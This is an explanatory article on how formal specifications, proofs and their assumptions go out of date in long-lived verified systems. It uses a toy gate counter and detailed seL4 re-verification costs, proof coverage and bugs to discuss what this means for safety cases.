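# How formal specifications and proofs age in long-lived verified systems, and what that means for AI safety cases

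## What a verified system consists of, and the ways it can go out of date

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a program does what it should. Engineers have applied it to compilers, cryptographic libraries and the innermost layers of operating systems, mostly where a fault would be dangerous or expensive. Besides the program, a verified system includes a *formal specification*, which states, in a logical language precise enough for proofs, what the program must do. It also includes a machine-checked proof that the program meets this specification. The proof covers every input within its scope, including those that nobody thought to test.

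Programs in use keep changing. Programmers add features and tidy the code, suppliers replace chips and compilers, and users' needs change. The specification and proof describe the system as it was when someone last updated them. It is therefore unclear how long a proof remains good evidence about the system in use, and whether it can support a lasting safety argument, including one for an AI system. *Toward Practical Deductive Verification* (Brugger, Denis and Müller, 2025) reports on interviews with 30 practitioners and identifies maintaining proofs for evolving software as a major barrier without mature solutions. Some interviewees considered verification most suitable for code that hardly changes.

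### A small verified system

Consider a room that may hold at most 50 people. It has one door, and a small computer controls a gate in that door. A visitor presses a button to enter, and a sensor signals each departure. Let *n* be the number of people on record as being inside, starting at 0. The specification has three lines:

1. On *enter*, if *n* < 50, the gate opens for one person and *n* becomes *n* + 1.
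2. On *enter*, if *n* = 50, the gate stays shut and *n* stays the same.
3. On *leave*, *n* becomes *n* − 1, or stays at 0 if it was already 0.

The program keeps the number in a one-byte variable called `count`, which can hold whole numbers from 0 to 255. On *enter*, if `count` is less than 50, the program adds one to it and opens the gate. On *leave*, it subtracts one unless `count` is 0.

The first line is needed, even though the gate is meant to keep the number down, because without it a permanently locked gate would satisfy the specification. *claimcheck* (2026), which presents a tool for comparing specifications with the intentions behind them, gives an example of the same problem in sorting. If the specification requires only that the output be in increasing order, a program that always returns an empty list provably meets it.

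Proving the gate program correct requires an *invariant*, a property that holds at the start and that every operation preserves. Here the invariant is 0 ≤ *n* ≤ 50. It holds at the start because *n* is 0. If *enter* occurs when *n* < 50, then *n* + 1 is at most 50, and if it occurs when *n* = 50, nothing changes. *Leave* never raises *n* and never takes it below 0. No sequence of operations can therefore take *n* outside the range, which is why the specification needs no line for *enter* at *n* = 51. The invariant also rules out overflow, in which a byte that holds 255 wraps round to 0 when the program adds one. Computer Things' *Three ways formally verified code can go wrong in practice* (2025) recalls informal correctness proofs of binary search, a standard method of looking things up in a sorted list, that missed overflow because they were based on integers without an upper limit.

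We still have to connect *n*, a mathematical number, to `count`, a byte in a chip. A *refinement proof* does this by showing that the more abstract specification allows everything the concrete program can do. We first state how the two levels correspond, in this case `count` = *n*, and then show that each step of the program preserves the correspondence. *seL4* (Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues, 2009) describes a proof of this kind for an operating-system kernel, the part of the system with unlimited access to the hardware. Invariants take a lot of work to prove in a program of that size, because the whole kernel has to preserve each one, including code that doesn't use the data involved. Around 80% of the properties in that proof were about preserving invariants.

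The gate is small enough to check on paper. For anything larger, people use a *proof assistant*, a program such as Isabelle, Rocq (formerly Coq), ACL2 or Lean, in which people or language models write proofs that a machine checks. The user usually writes a script of commands, such as "argue by induction" or "simplify". *QED at Large*, a survey of the field by Ringer, Sergey and colleagues (2020), describes the typical design, in which the tool turns the script into a detailed proof and a small checking program accepts or rejects it. An *SMT solver* (for "satisfiability modulo theories"), such as Z3, instead searches automatically for a proof of a logical formula, and it may succeed, fail or run out of time. In programming languages that build on solvers, such as Dafny, the programmer writes the specification and the invariants next to the code, and the tool searches for the proof again each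 time it runs.

### What the theorem takes for granted

The theorem about the gate has the form "if the assumptions hold, the code meets the specification". There are at least three assumptions:

- A1: the compiler translates the program faithfully into machine instructions.
- A2: the processor executes those instructions as the formal model of it predicts, and the byte that holds `count` changes only when the program writes to it.
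- A3: the program finishes handling one button press or sensor signal before it starts on the next.

Theorems about real systems have the same form. *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (Monniaux and Boulmé, 2022) summarizes the theorem for CompCert, a verified C compiler. If the compiler succeeds and the source program runs without undefined behaviour (operations to which C gives no meaning), then the assembly code has the same observable behaviour as the source program.

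A proof's *trusted base* is everything it takes for granted, including the model of the hardware, any unverified code, the compiler and the proof checker. The seL4 project's page *What the Proofs Assume* lists, among other things, about 340 lines of assembly code for ARM processors, about 1,200 lines of start-up code, and the correct behaviour of devices that can write directly to memory. The project considers the proof checker much less likely to cause problems than these items. *SoK* (2026), a survey of verification tools for a branch of cryptography, adds the theorem statement itself to the trusted base, since a checker will accept a proof of a misstated theorem.

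Nobody installs a gate for the sake of *n*, of course. The owner wants no more than 50 people in the room, and that is a fact about people and floor space, which the computer cannot observe directly. Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, separates three kinds of statement for this reason. The requirement *R* is the condition that people want to hold in the world. The specification *S* covers only events and states that the machine shares with its surroundings. The environment assertions *E* describe what is true of the surroundings whatever the machine does. The three should stand in the relation

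*E*, *S* ⊢ *R*

which means that *R* follows from *E* and *S* with no further knowledge of the environment. For the gate, *E* includes the assertions that one person passes at each opening, that the sensor signals every departure exactly once, and that there is no other way in. If two friends squeeze through together, the program still meets its specification, and the room may still end up overfull. A proof checker can confirm that *R* follows from *E* and *S*, provided somebody has written all three in logic. It cannot confirm that *E* is true.

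### Five changes to the gate

The first example is a refactoring, which changes the code but not its behaviour. A programmer replaces `count`, the number of people, with `free`, the number of free places, which starts at 50. Visitors notice no difference, and the specification and the assumptions are unaffected. The proof, however, relied on the correspondence `count` = *n*, and `count` no longer exists. The checker reports an error on its next run, and somebody has to supply the new correspondence, `free` = 50 − *n*, and redo the steps that depend on it. How much of the proof a refactoring breaks depends on the proof as well as the code. *How Stable Are LLM-Generated Proofs Under Program Refactoring?* (2026), a stress test of proofs by language models, concludes that robustness depends partly on which of several valid proofs one selects.

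Next, the owner asks for a feature that lets a guide key in a group of *k* people and have the gate admit them all. The specification doesn't cover this, so somebody must add a line, presumably with the condition *n* + *k* ≤ 50. The arguments about *enter* and *leave* still hold, but the new operation must preserve the invariant too. Suppose the programmer has reused the old test, whether `count` is below 50. With 49 people inside, the gate would admit a group of ten and bring the total to 59, so the proof attempt fails and exposes a real fault. In a large system, one feature can affect many invariants, and *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) cites an addition to seL4 that took around a person-year to re-verify.

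Whether the checker raises an alarm depends on where the feature is added. If a technician installs a separate, unverified program that lets staff open the gate by remote control, the checker still accepts the old proof, because the files it reads have not changed. The proof always depended on the assumption that no other program controls the gate, which is missing from the list above.

Upgrading the proof assistant can break a working proof script even though the gate and its specification have not changed. One possible reason is that the script uses names the tool generates automatically. Ringer and colleagues give an example of such a proof and recommend a version that avoids these names, since they may later change. With SMT solvers, even the order of the formulas can determine whether a proof succeeds, a problem known as proof instability. The theorem is still true in these cases, but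 someone has to spend time on the failure.

Suppose the hardware changes next. The supplier discontinues the old controller, and its replacement has two processor cores, one handling *enter* and the other handling *leave*. When `count` is 30, one visitor arrives just as another departs, and both cores read 30. The first writes 31, and the second then writes 29. There are still 30 people in the room, but the record is one too low, so on a busy evening the gate may admit a 51st person. Assumption A3 has failed, but the checker still accepts the proof because the program, specification and proof files have not changed. Klein and colleagues limited their own proof to single-processor machines, on the grounds that proofs about concurrent programs are much harder.

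In the last change, the fire authority lowers the limit to 40. This changes the requirement *R*, but the program, the specification and the proof still match one another, with a limit of 50, so every check passes and the gate admits ten people too many. The checker can detect the problem only once somebody edits the specification, and it then rejects the old program. It could also catch subtler mistakes. If the authority had raised the limit to 300 and the programmer had changed the number in both the program and the specification, the proof would have failed because a single byte cannot hold 300.

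A designer who expects such changes can prove the theorem once, for all limits up to 255, and keep the actual limit in a settings file. *Access Control as Verified Parse Constraints* (2026) similarly verifies the mechanism for access rules once, whereas traditional methods re-verify after every policy change. This approach saves proof work, but no proof then shows whether the limit in the file is right.

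### Breakage, drift and stale assumptions

Three terms describe these cases. *Proof breakage* occurs when a change makes the checker reject a proof it used to accept, so the damage is visible. The refactoring, the group button and the tool upgrade all caused it. *Specification drift* occurs when the specification no longer matches what people need or what the code does, but the proof still passes or nobody runs a check. The new fire limit caused drift. A *stale assumption* is a premise about hardware, environment or use that was true at the time of the proof and no longer is, or that nobody can check any more. The second processor core made A3 stale.

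Assumptions can become outdated without any new equipment. For example, regular visitors may discover that two people can pass at one opening. Jackson singles out human habits and traffic patterns, which a new system may itself change in ways that are very hard to predict, so that assertions about the environment eventually prove false.

Proof breakage creates the most daily work of these problems but is probably the least dangerous, since a failed proof shows where attention is needed. But the breakage only shows if somebody runs the check. Bhargavan (2026), in *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, calls proofs "living artifacts" and describes a rule at Cryspen, a company that develops verified cryptographic software, that any proposed change must re-verify all the code before it enters the shared version. Without such a rule, the refactored gate program would go into service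 with a proof about its predecessor, and the problem would be drift instead of breakage.

A careless repair can have the same effect. *Contract-Aware Rescue of a Drifted Isabelle Development* (Woodcock, Leite and colleagues, 2026) examines proofs about the controller of two water tanks, which the researchers had developed with help from ChatGPT. Isabelle accepted the finished work, which contained no unproved gaps, but the researchers found that 16 of the 100 declarations in their original outline had changed materially. At the tanks' capacity, "less than" had become "less than or equal to". Three of the four requirements in the conclusion of the main safety theorem had moved into its assumptions, so the theorem now assumed most of what it was meant to prove. Some of the 16 changes were improvements, and the classification rests on the researchers' own judgement, but moving the requirements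 is hard to justify.

A specification can also be wrong from the start. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) describes an encryption routine with a complete proof against a specification that was correct only for the smallest of the standard's parameter sets. This is not ageing, but the remedy is the same as for drift: a person has to compare the specification with its source, or tests have to expose the difference.

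### Why the theorem lasts and the safety claim may not

In *Software Aging*, Parnas imagines a computer scientist who objects to the idea that software ages, because software is a mathematical product and a theorem that was correct 200 years ago will be correct tomorrow. Parnas calls this "true but not really relevant".

The gate illustrates both halves of that reply. Its theorem says that *if* A1 to A3 hold, the program meets the specification. On the two-core controller A3 is false, so the theorem is still true but nobody can draw any conclusion from it about this gate. "The gate in this building is safe" is a different kind of statement, because it concerns a physical object on a given date. *BP* (Murray and van Oorschot, 2018) uses the terms deductive and inductive for this difference. Events in the world can refute a claim that a deployed system is secure, which is inductive and rests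 on observation, but they cannot refute a proof, which is deductive and concerns a formal model. The paper's example is row-hammer, an attack that alters memory cells without writing to them. Demonstrating it on a verified system does not refute the theorem, but it contradicts the second half of A2 and therefore a premise of the security claim.

A verified system can go out of date when people learn something new about its hardware, even if the hardware has not changed. Murray and van Oorschot also discuss Spectre, an attack that exploits the way modern processors execute instructions ahead of time on a guess. They describe a claim about which parts of a processor's cache a short piece of code can modify, and remark that it would have been unwise to make that claim after 3 January 2018, the day Spectre was made public.

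A false assumption does not show that the system is unsafe, either. Computer Things notes that people add some assumptions only to make a proof easier, so code can be free of bugs even where they do not hold. The two-core gate, for example, would count correctly if its makers had added a lock that keeps one core waiting while the other updates the number. Murray and van Oorschot ask how much a proof is still worth when one assumption out of a long list has failed, but they leave the question open.

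### Formal proofs as evidence in a safety case

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. The definition in the UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Case* also specifies both the use and the setting, and requires a "compelling, comprehensible and valid case". For the gate, the main claim would be that the room never holds more than 50 people during opening hours. The evidence would include the proof, measurements of the sensor's reliability, the fire authority's current notice and a record of which controller is in the wall. The argument would have to connect this evidence to the claim and justify the boundary of the trusted base. *Certified Control* (2021), a proposal for self-driving cars, requires the safety case to show that components outside that base cannot affect the critical properties. The gate's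 safety case could not show this for the staff remote control.

In such an argument, the proof supports only the step from the assumptions to the claim that the program meets its specification. Proof breakage removes the support for that step until somebody finishes re-verification, and in the meantime the operator must either keep running the old version or run one without a proof. Specification drift is harder to notice. When the fire limit changes, the proof still shows that the program meets its specification, but meeting the specification no longer means meeting the requirement. With a stale assumption, every document in the file can remain correct as written even though the argument no longer applies to the installation it describes.

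Rerunning the proof checker detects only the first of these problems. People have to find the others by comparing the specification with current needs, and the assumptions with the equipment and how it is used. Murray and van Oorschot observed in 2018 that, outside certification laboratories, few people had any incentive to track and validate the assumptions behind proofs.

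## seL4: what each kind of change cost to prove again

seL4 is a *microkernel*, a kernel reduced to a few basic functions, such as switching between programs, passing messages between them and controlling who may use which memory. It has about 10,000 lines of C, whereas the gate program had one invariant and a handful of instructions. Its developers completed the first version of its proof in July 2009 and have kept repairing and extending it since. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2014) gives effort figures for the original proof and for several later changes, so we can compare the work of changing the code with the work of restoring the proof.

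### The layers of the proof and the original effort

The proof connects three descriptions of the kernel. The *abstract specification* describes what each operation does from the user's point of view. It leaves some choices open, such as which waiting thread (a sequence of instructions) runs next. The *executable specification* defines the data structures and algorithms. The developers produced it by writing a prototype in Haskell, a functional programming language, and translating it automatically into Isabelle. The third description is the C code, which they wrote by hand so that it would run fast. One refinement proof, here called the design proof, links the abstract specification to the executable one. Another, the code proof, links the executable specification to the C. The team later proved security properties of the abstract specification and showed that the compiled machine code matches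 the C.

Building the kernel took 2.2 person-years, and the proof took about 20. About 9 of those 20 went into reusable tools and libraries. The other 11, about five times the work of building the kernel, went into proving seL4 itself, with 8 for the design proof and 3 for the code proof. The team expected a similar proof for a new kernel to take 6 person-years, since the tools now exist.

Other authors often quote these numbers loosely. Gernot Heiser, one of the kernel's designers, writes in *Benchmarking Crimes Meet Formal Verification* (2025), a post on his blog microkerneldude, that they give the effort of verifying seL4 as 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof, although tools generated some of those lines. He counts 165,000 handwritten lines. But *Proof Statistics*, a page by Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind the kernel, describes all 200,000 as manually written.

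Much of the original effort was already maintenance in a sense, because the proof work kept leading to changes in the specifications and code. The design proof led to some 300 changes in the abstract specification and 200 in the executable one. About half fixed bugs, and the rest made the proof easier. The code proof then uncovered 144 defects in the C code, on top of 16 that testing and student projects had found.

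### The cost of individual changes

The table lists the effort that Klein and colleagues report for particular changes, from least to most. A person-month is a twelfth of a person-year.

| Change | Programming work | Work to restore or extend the proof |
|---|---|---|
| Small local optimisation | about 1 day | 2–3 days |
| System call that batches existing calls | 1 day | under 0.25 person-months |
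| Scheduler change to close an information leak | not stated | 1.8 person-months |
| Fast path for messages | not stated | 5 person-months |
| Scheduler redesign for faster worst-case response | not stated | 9 person-months |
| Reply capabilities | under 5% of the code | about 1 person-year |
| Deterministic abstract specification | almost none | 18.5 person-months |
| Interrupts, page tables and address spaces | several person-months | 1.5–2 person-years |

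Small optimisations are easy to re-verify because users cannot observe them, so the abstract specification stays the same and mostly only the code proof has to change. The team found that the effort was always low and roughly proportional to the size of the change. In one case, knowing the invariants let the team reduce an optimisation from about 20 lines to one.

The fast path, a short cut through the kernel for the most common kind of message, was a much larger optimisation. One experienced engineer verified it part-time over seven months and had to extend the proof tools. *L4.verified 3 years later* (Klein, 2012) shows from the project's commit history that the fast path changed the C code but had little effect on the specifications above it. The verification also exposed a few defects in rare cases, and the checks added to fix them increased the time per message from 224 to 259 processor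 cycles. Further tuning reduced this to 227, compared with 188 for the fastest unverified version. The team saw no fundamental obstacle to verifying the remaining optimisations, but doubted that every small gain was worth the proof work.

The batching call combines a fixed sequence of existing system calls into one. It is a new feature that hardly interacts with others. It took a day to design and program, and less than a quarter of a person-month (about five working days) to prove.

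The team added interrupts, page tables and address spaces between the first version of the kernel and the full one, changing about 12% of the existing Haskell code and adding another 37%. The old invariants needed only minor adjustments, but the new code required many new ones, which the older operations also had to preserve.

Klein and colleagues also express two of these costs as percentages, which are easy to misread. They put the work on interrupts and page tables at about 32% of the time previously spent on verification, and the work on reply capabilities at 17% of the original proof effort. Dividing each cost by its percentage gives the base:

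- interrupts and page tables: 1.5 / 0.32 ≈ 4.7 and 2 / 0.32 ≈ 6.3 person-years
- reply capabilities: 1 / 0.17 ≈ 5.9 person-years

Both figures are consistent with a base of about 6 person-years, presumably the effort up to some earlier point in the project, but not with the final total of 11. The work on reply capabilities equals about 9% of that total, and the work on interrupts and page tables equals between 14% and 18%.

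Verification also saves some work. Code normally has to be changed often to fix implementation bugs, but Klein and colleagues report that this is no longer needed once the kernel is verified.

The figures in the table are not a reliable guide to the effort other changes would take. Klein and colleagues say that they cannot quantify this effort in general, and that it depends on how much code a change touches, how many invariants it affects and how localised it is. The figures for the original proof are rough estimates, whereas for the fast path and the security proofs the team counted every contributor's effort week by week.

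The table also covers only changes that the team chose to verify. Developers try out new features on an experimental branch and talk to the verification team before moving them into the main version, because the proof must then be repaired. In 2014 a change to the way the kernel revokes certain access rights was still waiting, and the team expected its proof to take significant effort. On the project's mailing list, Gerwin Klein (2015) called predicting the effort for a new proof "a bit of a black art" and said the team tries to pick changes that suit the way seL4 works. An arbitrary change, such as one chosen by a customer, would probably take more effort to prove than a comparable change in the table.

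### Why a small change can be so expensive

Reply capabilities made up less than 5% of the code, yet they took about half as much effort to verify as the interrupts and page tables. In seL4, a *capability* is an unforgeable token that entitles a program to use a particular object, such as a region of memory or a message channel. A reply capability lets a server program answer a client program's request. The kernel creates one in the server when the request arrives and deletes it as soon as the server has used it.

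Creating and deleting capabilities is safe only under a long list of conditions. The original kernel did both in only a few places, where the team had proved that the conditions held. With reply capabilities, the kernel had to do both whenever programs exchanged such messages. The team had to prove the conditions again for many new paths through the code, and some of the conditions were false there. When that happened, the team either worked out a special-case proof or changed an existing invariant, which it then had to prove again for the whole kernel.

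This last step takes so much work because every operation must preserve every invariant. As a rough count, a kernel with *m* operations and *k* invariants has *m* × *k* facts to prove. The gate had two operations and one invariant, so there were two facts. With 40 operations and 50 invariants, there would be 2,000. Adding an operation then adds 50 facts, and adding an invariant adds 40. Changing an existing invariant means proving its 40 facts again, along with redoing any other proof that relied on the old version. These counts don't depend on how many lines of code change. The real figures for seL4 are less regular, but invariants took about 6.4 of the 8 person-years spent on the design proof.

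Restoring the proof after the scheduler redesign took nine person-months. In the original kernel, a thread that stopped to wait for a message stayed in the queue of threads ready to run, because it would probably be ready again soon. This saved time on average, but occasionally the scheduler had to remove many waiting threads before it found one that could run. The new design keeps waiting threads out of the queue. Programmers made the change in small steps, but it affected almost every interaction with the scheduler, broke a few existing invariants and introduced a new kernel-wide invariant that every thread in the queue can run.

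### A new property that required a new specification

The most instructive proof effort in the table involved almost no change to the code. After the original proof, the team worked to prove that seL4 enforces *confidentiality*, meaning that a program cannot learn anything about another program's data without permission. They had already proved *integrity*, meaning that no program can change data without permission. Proving integrity for the abstract specification took only 7.4 person-months, and the refinement proofs then extended the result to the C code. The team estimated that proving it directly for the code would have taken about ten times as long.

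Confidentiality does not carry over from the specification to the code as easily as integrity does. Integrity concerns one run of the system at a time. The specification allows every run of the code, so if integrity holds for all the runs the specification allows, it also holds for the code. Confidentiality requires that an outsider cannot tell apart two runs that differ only in a secret. Suppose the specification allows either thread A or thread B to go next. The code might pick A when a secret bit is 0 and B when it is 1. The refinement proof still holds because the specification allows both choices, but anyone who sees which thread runs can read the secret.

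The team therefore had to remove from the abstract specification every open choice whose outcome users could observe, and then update the existing correctness proofs to match. This took 18.5 person-months, or 45% of the 40.7 spent in total. Changing the scheduler, which could itself leak information, took another 1.8, and the confidentiality proofs themselves took 20.4. The existing specification and proofs had been good enough for their original purpose, but the specification was too loose for proving confidentiality, which nobody had tried to do with it before. A proof can therefore need a lot of work even when the program stays the same.

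### The size of a statement and the size of its proof

If each feature adds both operations and invariants, *m* and *k* both grow with the kernel, and the number of facts to prove grows roughly with the square of the kernel's size. *Empirical study towards a leading indicator for cost of formal software verification* (Matichuk, Murray and colleagues, 2015) looked for such a pattern in 15,018 lemmas (intermediate theorems) with about 215,000 lines of proof. The lemmas came from four parts of the seL4 proof and from the two largest software-verification projects in Isabelle's public Archive of Formal Proofs.

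Matichuk (2018), in *Automation for Proof Engineering*, describes the method in detail. The size of a statement is the number of different definitions needed to write it, including the definitions that those definitions use, and so on all the way down. The size of a proof is the number of lines for the lemma and for all the lemmas it depends on within the same project. In all six collections, a quadratic curve described the relation between the two. For the invariants of the abstract specification, with statement size *s* and proof size *p*, the curve was

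*p* = 0.04325*s*² − 4.399*s* + 100.4

The statement of the main theorem in this collection has a size of 949. For that size, the formula predicts a proof of about 34,900 lines, and the actual proof has 32,214. For a statement half that size, the formula predicts about 7,750 lines, so doubling the statement's size makes the predicted proof about four and a half times as long.

These values of *s* are adjusted because engineers often state a lemma more specifically than necessary, and a lemma that mentions the whole kernel unnecessarily looks far larger than its proof would suggest. With the plain count, R², the share of the variation that the curve accounts for, ranged from 0.154 to 0.845. When Matichuk left out definitions that the proof never used, R² rose to between 0.694 and 0.937. But nobody can calculate the adjusted size exactly until the proof is finished, so it is more useful for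 explaining past proof effort than for predicting future effort. The points are also not independent, because large lemmas include the lines of the smaller ones they build on, which may make the pattern look more regular than it is.

The quadratic relation between specification size and proof size does not hold for all proofs. Fermat's Last Theorem, for example, takes one line to state, but mathematicians needed more than 350 years to prove it. In *Provably Trustworthy Systems*, Klein, Andronick and colleagues report that the relation held well for only about 50 of some 200 articles they examined in the Isabelle archive, though software verification was strongly represented among those 50. They also found that effort in person-weeks grew in proportion to the number of proof lines. Together, these results suggest that effort grows with the square of specification size, but they point out that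 the studies did not measure quite the same things.

Nor did these studies cover maintenance, as Klein and colleagues make clear. Still, we can check roughly whether the relation would have predicted the costs of change. If total effort is proportional to *s*², enlarging the system by *d* adds an amount proportional to

(*s* + *d*)² − *s*² = 2*sd* + *d*²

The interrupts and page tables added 37% to the Haskell code. If the specification grew by the same share, the formula would predict 88% more proof effort, but the team reported 32%. Reply capabilities added at most 5% to the code, so under the same assumption the formula would predict at most 10% more effort, but the team reported 17%. The exact figures deserve little weight, because code size is only a proxy for specification size and the team had become more experienced in the meantime. But they are consistent with what happened with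 reply capabilities, where the affected invariants mattered more than the amount of code.

Dividing a system into independent parts should, in theory, reduce the effort of proving it. In his microkerneldude post, Heiser calculates that if effort is proportional to *S*², splitting a specification of size *S* into *k* equal modules makes the total proportional to *k* × (*S*/*k*)² = *S*²/*k*. Ten modules would cut the effort to a tenth, before adding the work of proving that they function together. Heiser doubts that this would help much with seL4, because a microkernel is what remains after its designers have removed everything that is easy to separate, and almost all of its parts depend on one another.

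### Keeping a growing proof in working order

After 2009 the C code stayed at around 10,000 lines, but the proof grew from 200,000 lines to about 500,000 in 2015 and 1 million in 2021. The additions included new security properties, proofs about the machine code and support for more processor architectures, and each one increased the amount of proof that a later change could break.

*Challenges and Experiences in Managing Large-Scale Proofs*, by Bourke, Daum and colleagues, describes daily work on the seL4 repository when it held about 390,000 lines and 22,000 hand-written lemmas. According to the paper, maintenance gradually becomes the main activity, and much of it is tidying up, such as renaming and moving lemmas or removing duplicates. Even these simple edits were slow, because a full check of the proof took eight hours. The team built a tool called Levity that moved lemmas to more suitable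 files overnight. Levity relied on internal functions of Isabelle, and several essential ones had disappeared by the time the engineers prepared a public release for a newer version of Isabelle, so they had to rewrite the tool.

By 2021 the team had a broader set of measures to keep proofs from breaking. In *Proof Robustness in the seL4 verification*, Klein and Kolanski (2021) explain what each measure contributes and why none is sufficient.

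A *type* in a programming or proof language restricts the values that a variable can hold. If an identifier's type holds only 7 bits, nobody has to prove an invariant that the identifier never exceeds 7 bits, so there is no such proof for later changes to break. But introducing a new type is itself a change that takes effort, and some properties are too complicated for the type system to express.

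Abstraction hides details so that proofs don't depend on them. The layers of the seL4 proof are the main example, since many optimisations of the C code leave the security proofs untouched. The same idea works on a small scale inside a proof script. An engineer can cite a named collection of facts about sizes instead of the definition that fixes the size of one table, so that only the collection needs updating when a size changes. Abstraction takes foresight, and if a change breaks the abstraction itself, the repair can take a lot of work. Klein and Kolanski mention support for multiple processor cores as a feature that was hard to hide this way. The team has also separated the parts of the proof that are specific to one processor architecture from the parts that apply to all, though such divisions can conflict with the code's structure and speed.

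Automation helps because a procedure that searches for a proof is more likely to still work after a change than a fixed list of steps. For example, one of the team's commands states and proves simple properties for whole groups of functions at once. Klein and Kolanski did not think fully automatic proof was ready for a system like seL4, but that was before language models began to write Isabelle proofs in earnest.

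The remaining measure is organisational. By 2014, a server was rechecking the proofs after every change committed to the shared version and identifying the parts that needed repair. The later system also records which proof version belongs to each code version, and lets outside contributors test whether their changes affect the proof. This guards against the kind of drift that threatened the refactored gate.

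Klein and Kolanski give no before-and-after comparison, so it is hard to tell how much work any of these measures saves. They report that the proof has grown fivefold and is still kept up to date with the code. This is some evidence that the methods help, but it does not separate their effect from that of steady funding and experienced staff. Trustworthy Systems' *Proof Measurement and Estimation*, which presents the group's research on proof effort, lists among its questions how much rework comes from discovering invariants along the way and how much from fixing bugs.

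A later paper, *Reducing the reliance on verification experts for seL4 proofs* (Klein, 2023), says that updating the proof for another circuit board takes between a few days and a few weeks if the proofs already cover the board's processor architecture. This range is an experienced engineer's estimate, not a logged average, and Klein's company, Proofcraft, sells these updates. The update is usually easy, but each board then has its own copy of the proof. Checking one copy takes more than six hours, and when something breaks, engineers have to repair many copies.

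Klein proposes replacing the board-specific values in the existing proofs, such as the address where memory begins, with general conditions, for example that the address must be a multiple of a certain number. The team would prove once that every value meeting the conditions is safe. The software that builds the kernel could then check a new board's values automatically, usually without anyone having to change the proof. Somebody would still have to make sure that the values describe the actual board, which Klein expects to be easier by testing than by proof.

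## seL4: which kernels the proofs cover, and who keeps them current

The seL4 proofs cover only some configurations of the kernel. A *configuration* is the processor architecture, circuit board and set of optional features that a programmer chooses when building it. The build tools generate C code for that configuration, and the proofs are about this generated code. Changing a single option can therefore produce a kernel that no proof covers, even though its source files and version number are the same.

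### Coverage by processor and property

The original proof covered only one instruction set (Armv7), one 32-bit mode, one platform and one processor core (Brecknell 2020, *Adapting to demand*). Proof engineers have since extended it to other architectures, and they have to recheck even the shared parts for each one.

The table shows the state of the proofs at the end of August 2026 and the year each was finished. It combines the *Verified Configurations* list from the seL4 Foundation, which maintains the kernel, with announcements by Proofcraft (2026) and a timeline in *Resurrecting seL4's WCET Analysis* (Sillitoe, Basit and colleagues, 2026). *Functional correctness* means that the C code meets the abstract specification. MCS is a version of the kernel that manages processor time differently.

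| Kernel | Functional correctness | Integrity | Confidentiality | Machine code matches C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm, 32-bit | 2009 | 2011 | 2013 | yes |
| x86, 64-bit | 2018, without the fast path | no | no | no |
| RISC-V, 64-bit | 2020 | 2021 | 2021 | 2021 |
| Arm, 64-bit | 2024 | 2025 | August 2026 | no |
| MCS on RISC-V, 64-bit | June 2026 | no | no | no |
| MCS on Arm, 64-bit | still to come | no | no | no |

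Coverage varies even within a row. For 32-bit Arm, all four properties hold on the Sabre Lite board, but the Foundation lists only functional correctness for the i.MX8MM board. No configuration has a proof for the start-up code, the debugging interfaces or the hardware unit that restricts which memory a device can reach.

The project's own documents also use "verified" in more than one sense. The seL4 Foundation's *Supported platforms* counts a board as verified only once all its proofs are complete, including those for integrity and information flow. The Foundation's *seL4 Version 14.0.0 Release* (2025) announces that every supported Arm platform now has a "verified configuration", which may mean functional correctness alone. This was still a large step, since only 18 of 32 configurations were verified according to 2024 slides on the Foundation's site.

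All the proofs assume a single processor core, as the gate's did. Proofcraft is extending them to a design that runs a separate copy of the kernel on each core, so the cores don't have to update the same kernel data.

### Serious bugs outside the proofs

The release notes for seL4 versions 13.0.0 to 16.0.0 (July 2024 to July 2026) list five faults that the maintainers rate as critical. Four affected only unverified configurations. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 13.0.0 Release* (2024) describes one of these, a crash in multicore Arm kernels with virtual-machine support. The maintainers had not tested this combination thoroughly, but people generally assumed it worked. The Foundation's *Revision History for seL4* shows that a second crash, in 64-bit Arm kernels without virtual-machine support, had been present since version 5.0.0.

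Version 14.0.0 fixed a crash that had affected x86 kernels since version 4.0.0. The most dangerous fault was also on x86. According to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026), a malicious guest system and the program managing it could together make the kernel run any code they chose, which would give them control of the whole machine.

The fifth critical fault also affected verified configurations. Processors keep copies of recently used data in a fast memory called a cache, and programs sometimes ask the kernel to synchronize the cache with main memory, an operation called cache maintenance. On 32-bit Arm, a program could make a region of memory accessible through a table, remove that table, and then request cache maintenance for the region. The kernel did not check whether the region was still accessible, so the processor raised an exception inside the kernel and the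 system crashed. The proofs could not expose this fault because they assume that cache maintenance works correctly. A less severe fault, also in verified configurations, let one thread's value in a processor register overwrite another's. This fault was in the code for switching between threads, which the proofs also assume is correct.

None of these bugs contradicts a theorem, but the crash does affect what users may conclude from one. Heiser wrote in *seL4: Operating Systems With the Reliability of Mathematics* (March 2026) that verification implies "no kernel exceptions, crashes or other undefined behavior". Earlier in the article, he had listed assumptions, including that the assembly code is correct and the hardware is correctly understood. A reader who remembered only the conclusion would have been wrong about the 32-bit Arm kernel. The fault was in every earlier version, so the assumption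 had not become stale. When the maintainers fixed the similar crash on 64-bit Arm in 2024, they noted that 32-bit kernels were unaffected. That was true of that fault, but a related one remained in the 32-bit Arm kernel for two more years.

For version 17.0.0, released later in 2026, the maintainers audited code in verified configurations that the proofs don't cover. The seL4 Foundation thanks the AI company Anthropic in *seL4 News* for reporting several of the issues. Extending the proofs to new code also continues to uncover faults. While proving integrity for 64-bit Arm, Ryan Barry found that the kernel could undo a program's changes to a virtual machine's timer. Alison Felizzi found the same bug independently.

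### MCS: available for years before its proof

A *mixed-criticality system* runs tasks of different importance on one processor. Heiser gives the example of a control loop that must run every 100 milliseconds and needs 20 milliseconds each time. If the control loop always has the highest priority, it may hold the processor so long that the system loses network packets. If the network driver has the highest priority, a faulty driver could keep the control loop from running. The MCS kernel solves this by giving each task a time budget. It might allow the driver 2 microseconds in every 10, which leaves 80% of the processor for everything else.

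*It's Time* (2016) sets out the design behind MCS and describes the maintainers' commitment to re-verify any change to the main kernel. Developers first kept the new scheduling on a separate experimental branch, which was in official maintenance by 2017. The release notes for version 12.1.0 list more than a dozen changes to the MCS option, so it was part of the regular releases by June 2021. Proofcraft announced the functional correctness proof for RISC-V on 29 June 2026, ten years after the design paper. Users could therefore build MCS from an official release for at least five years before its C code had a proof.

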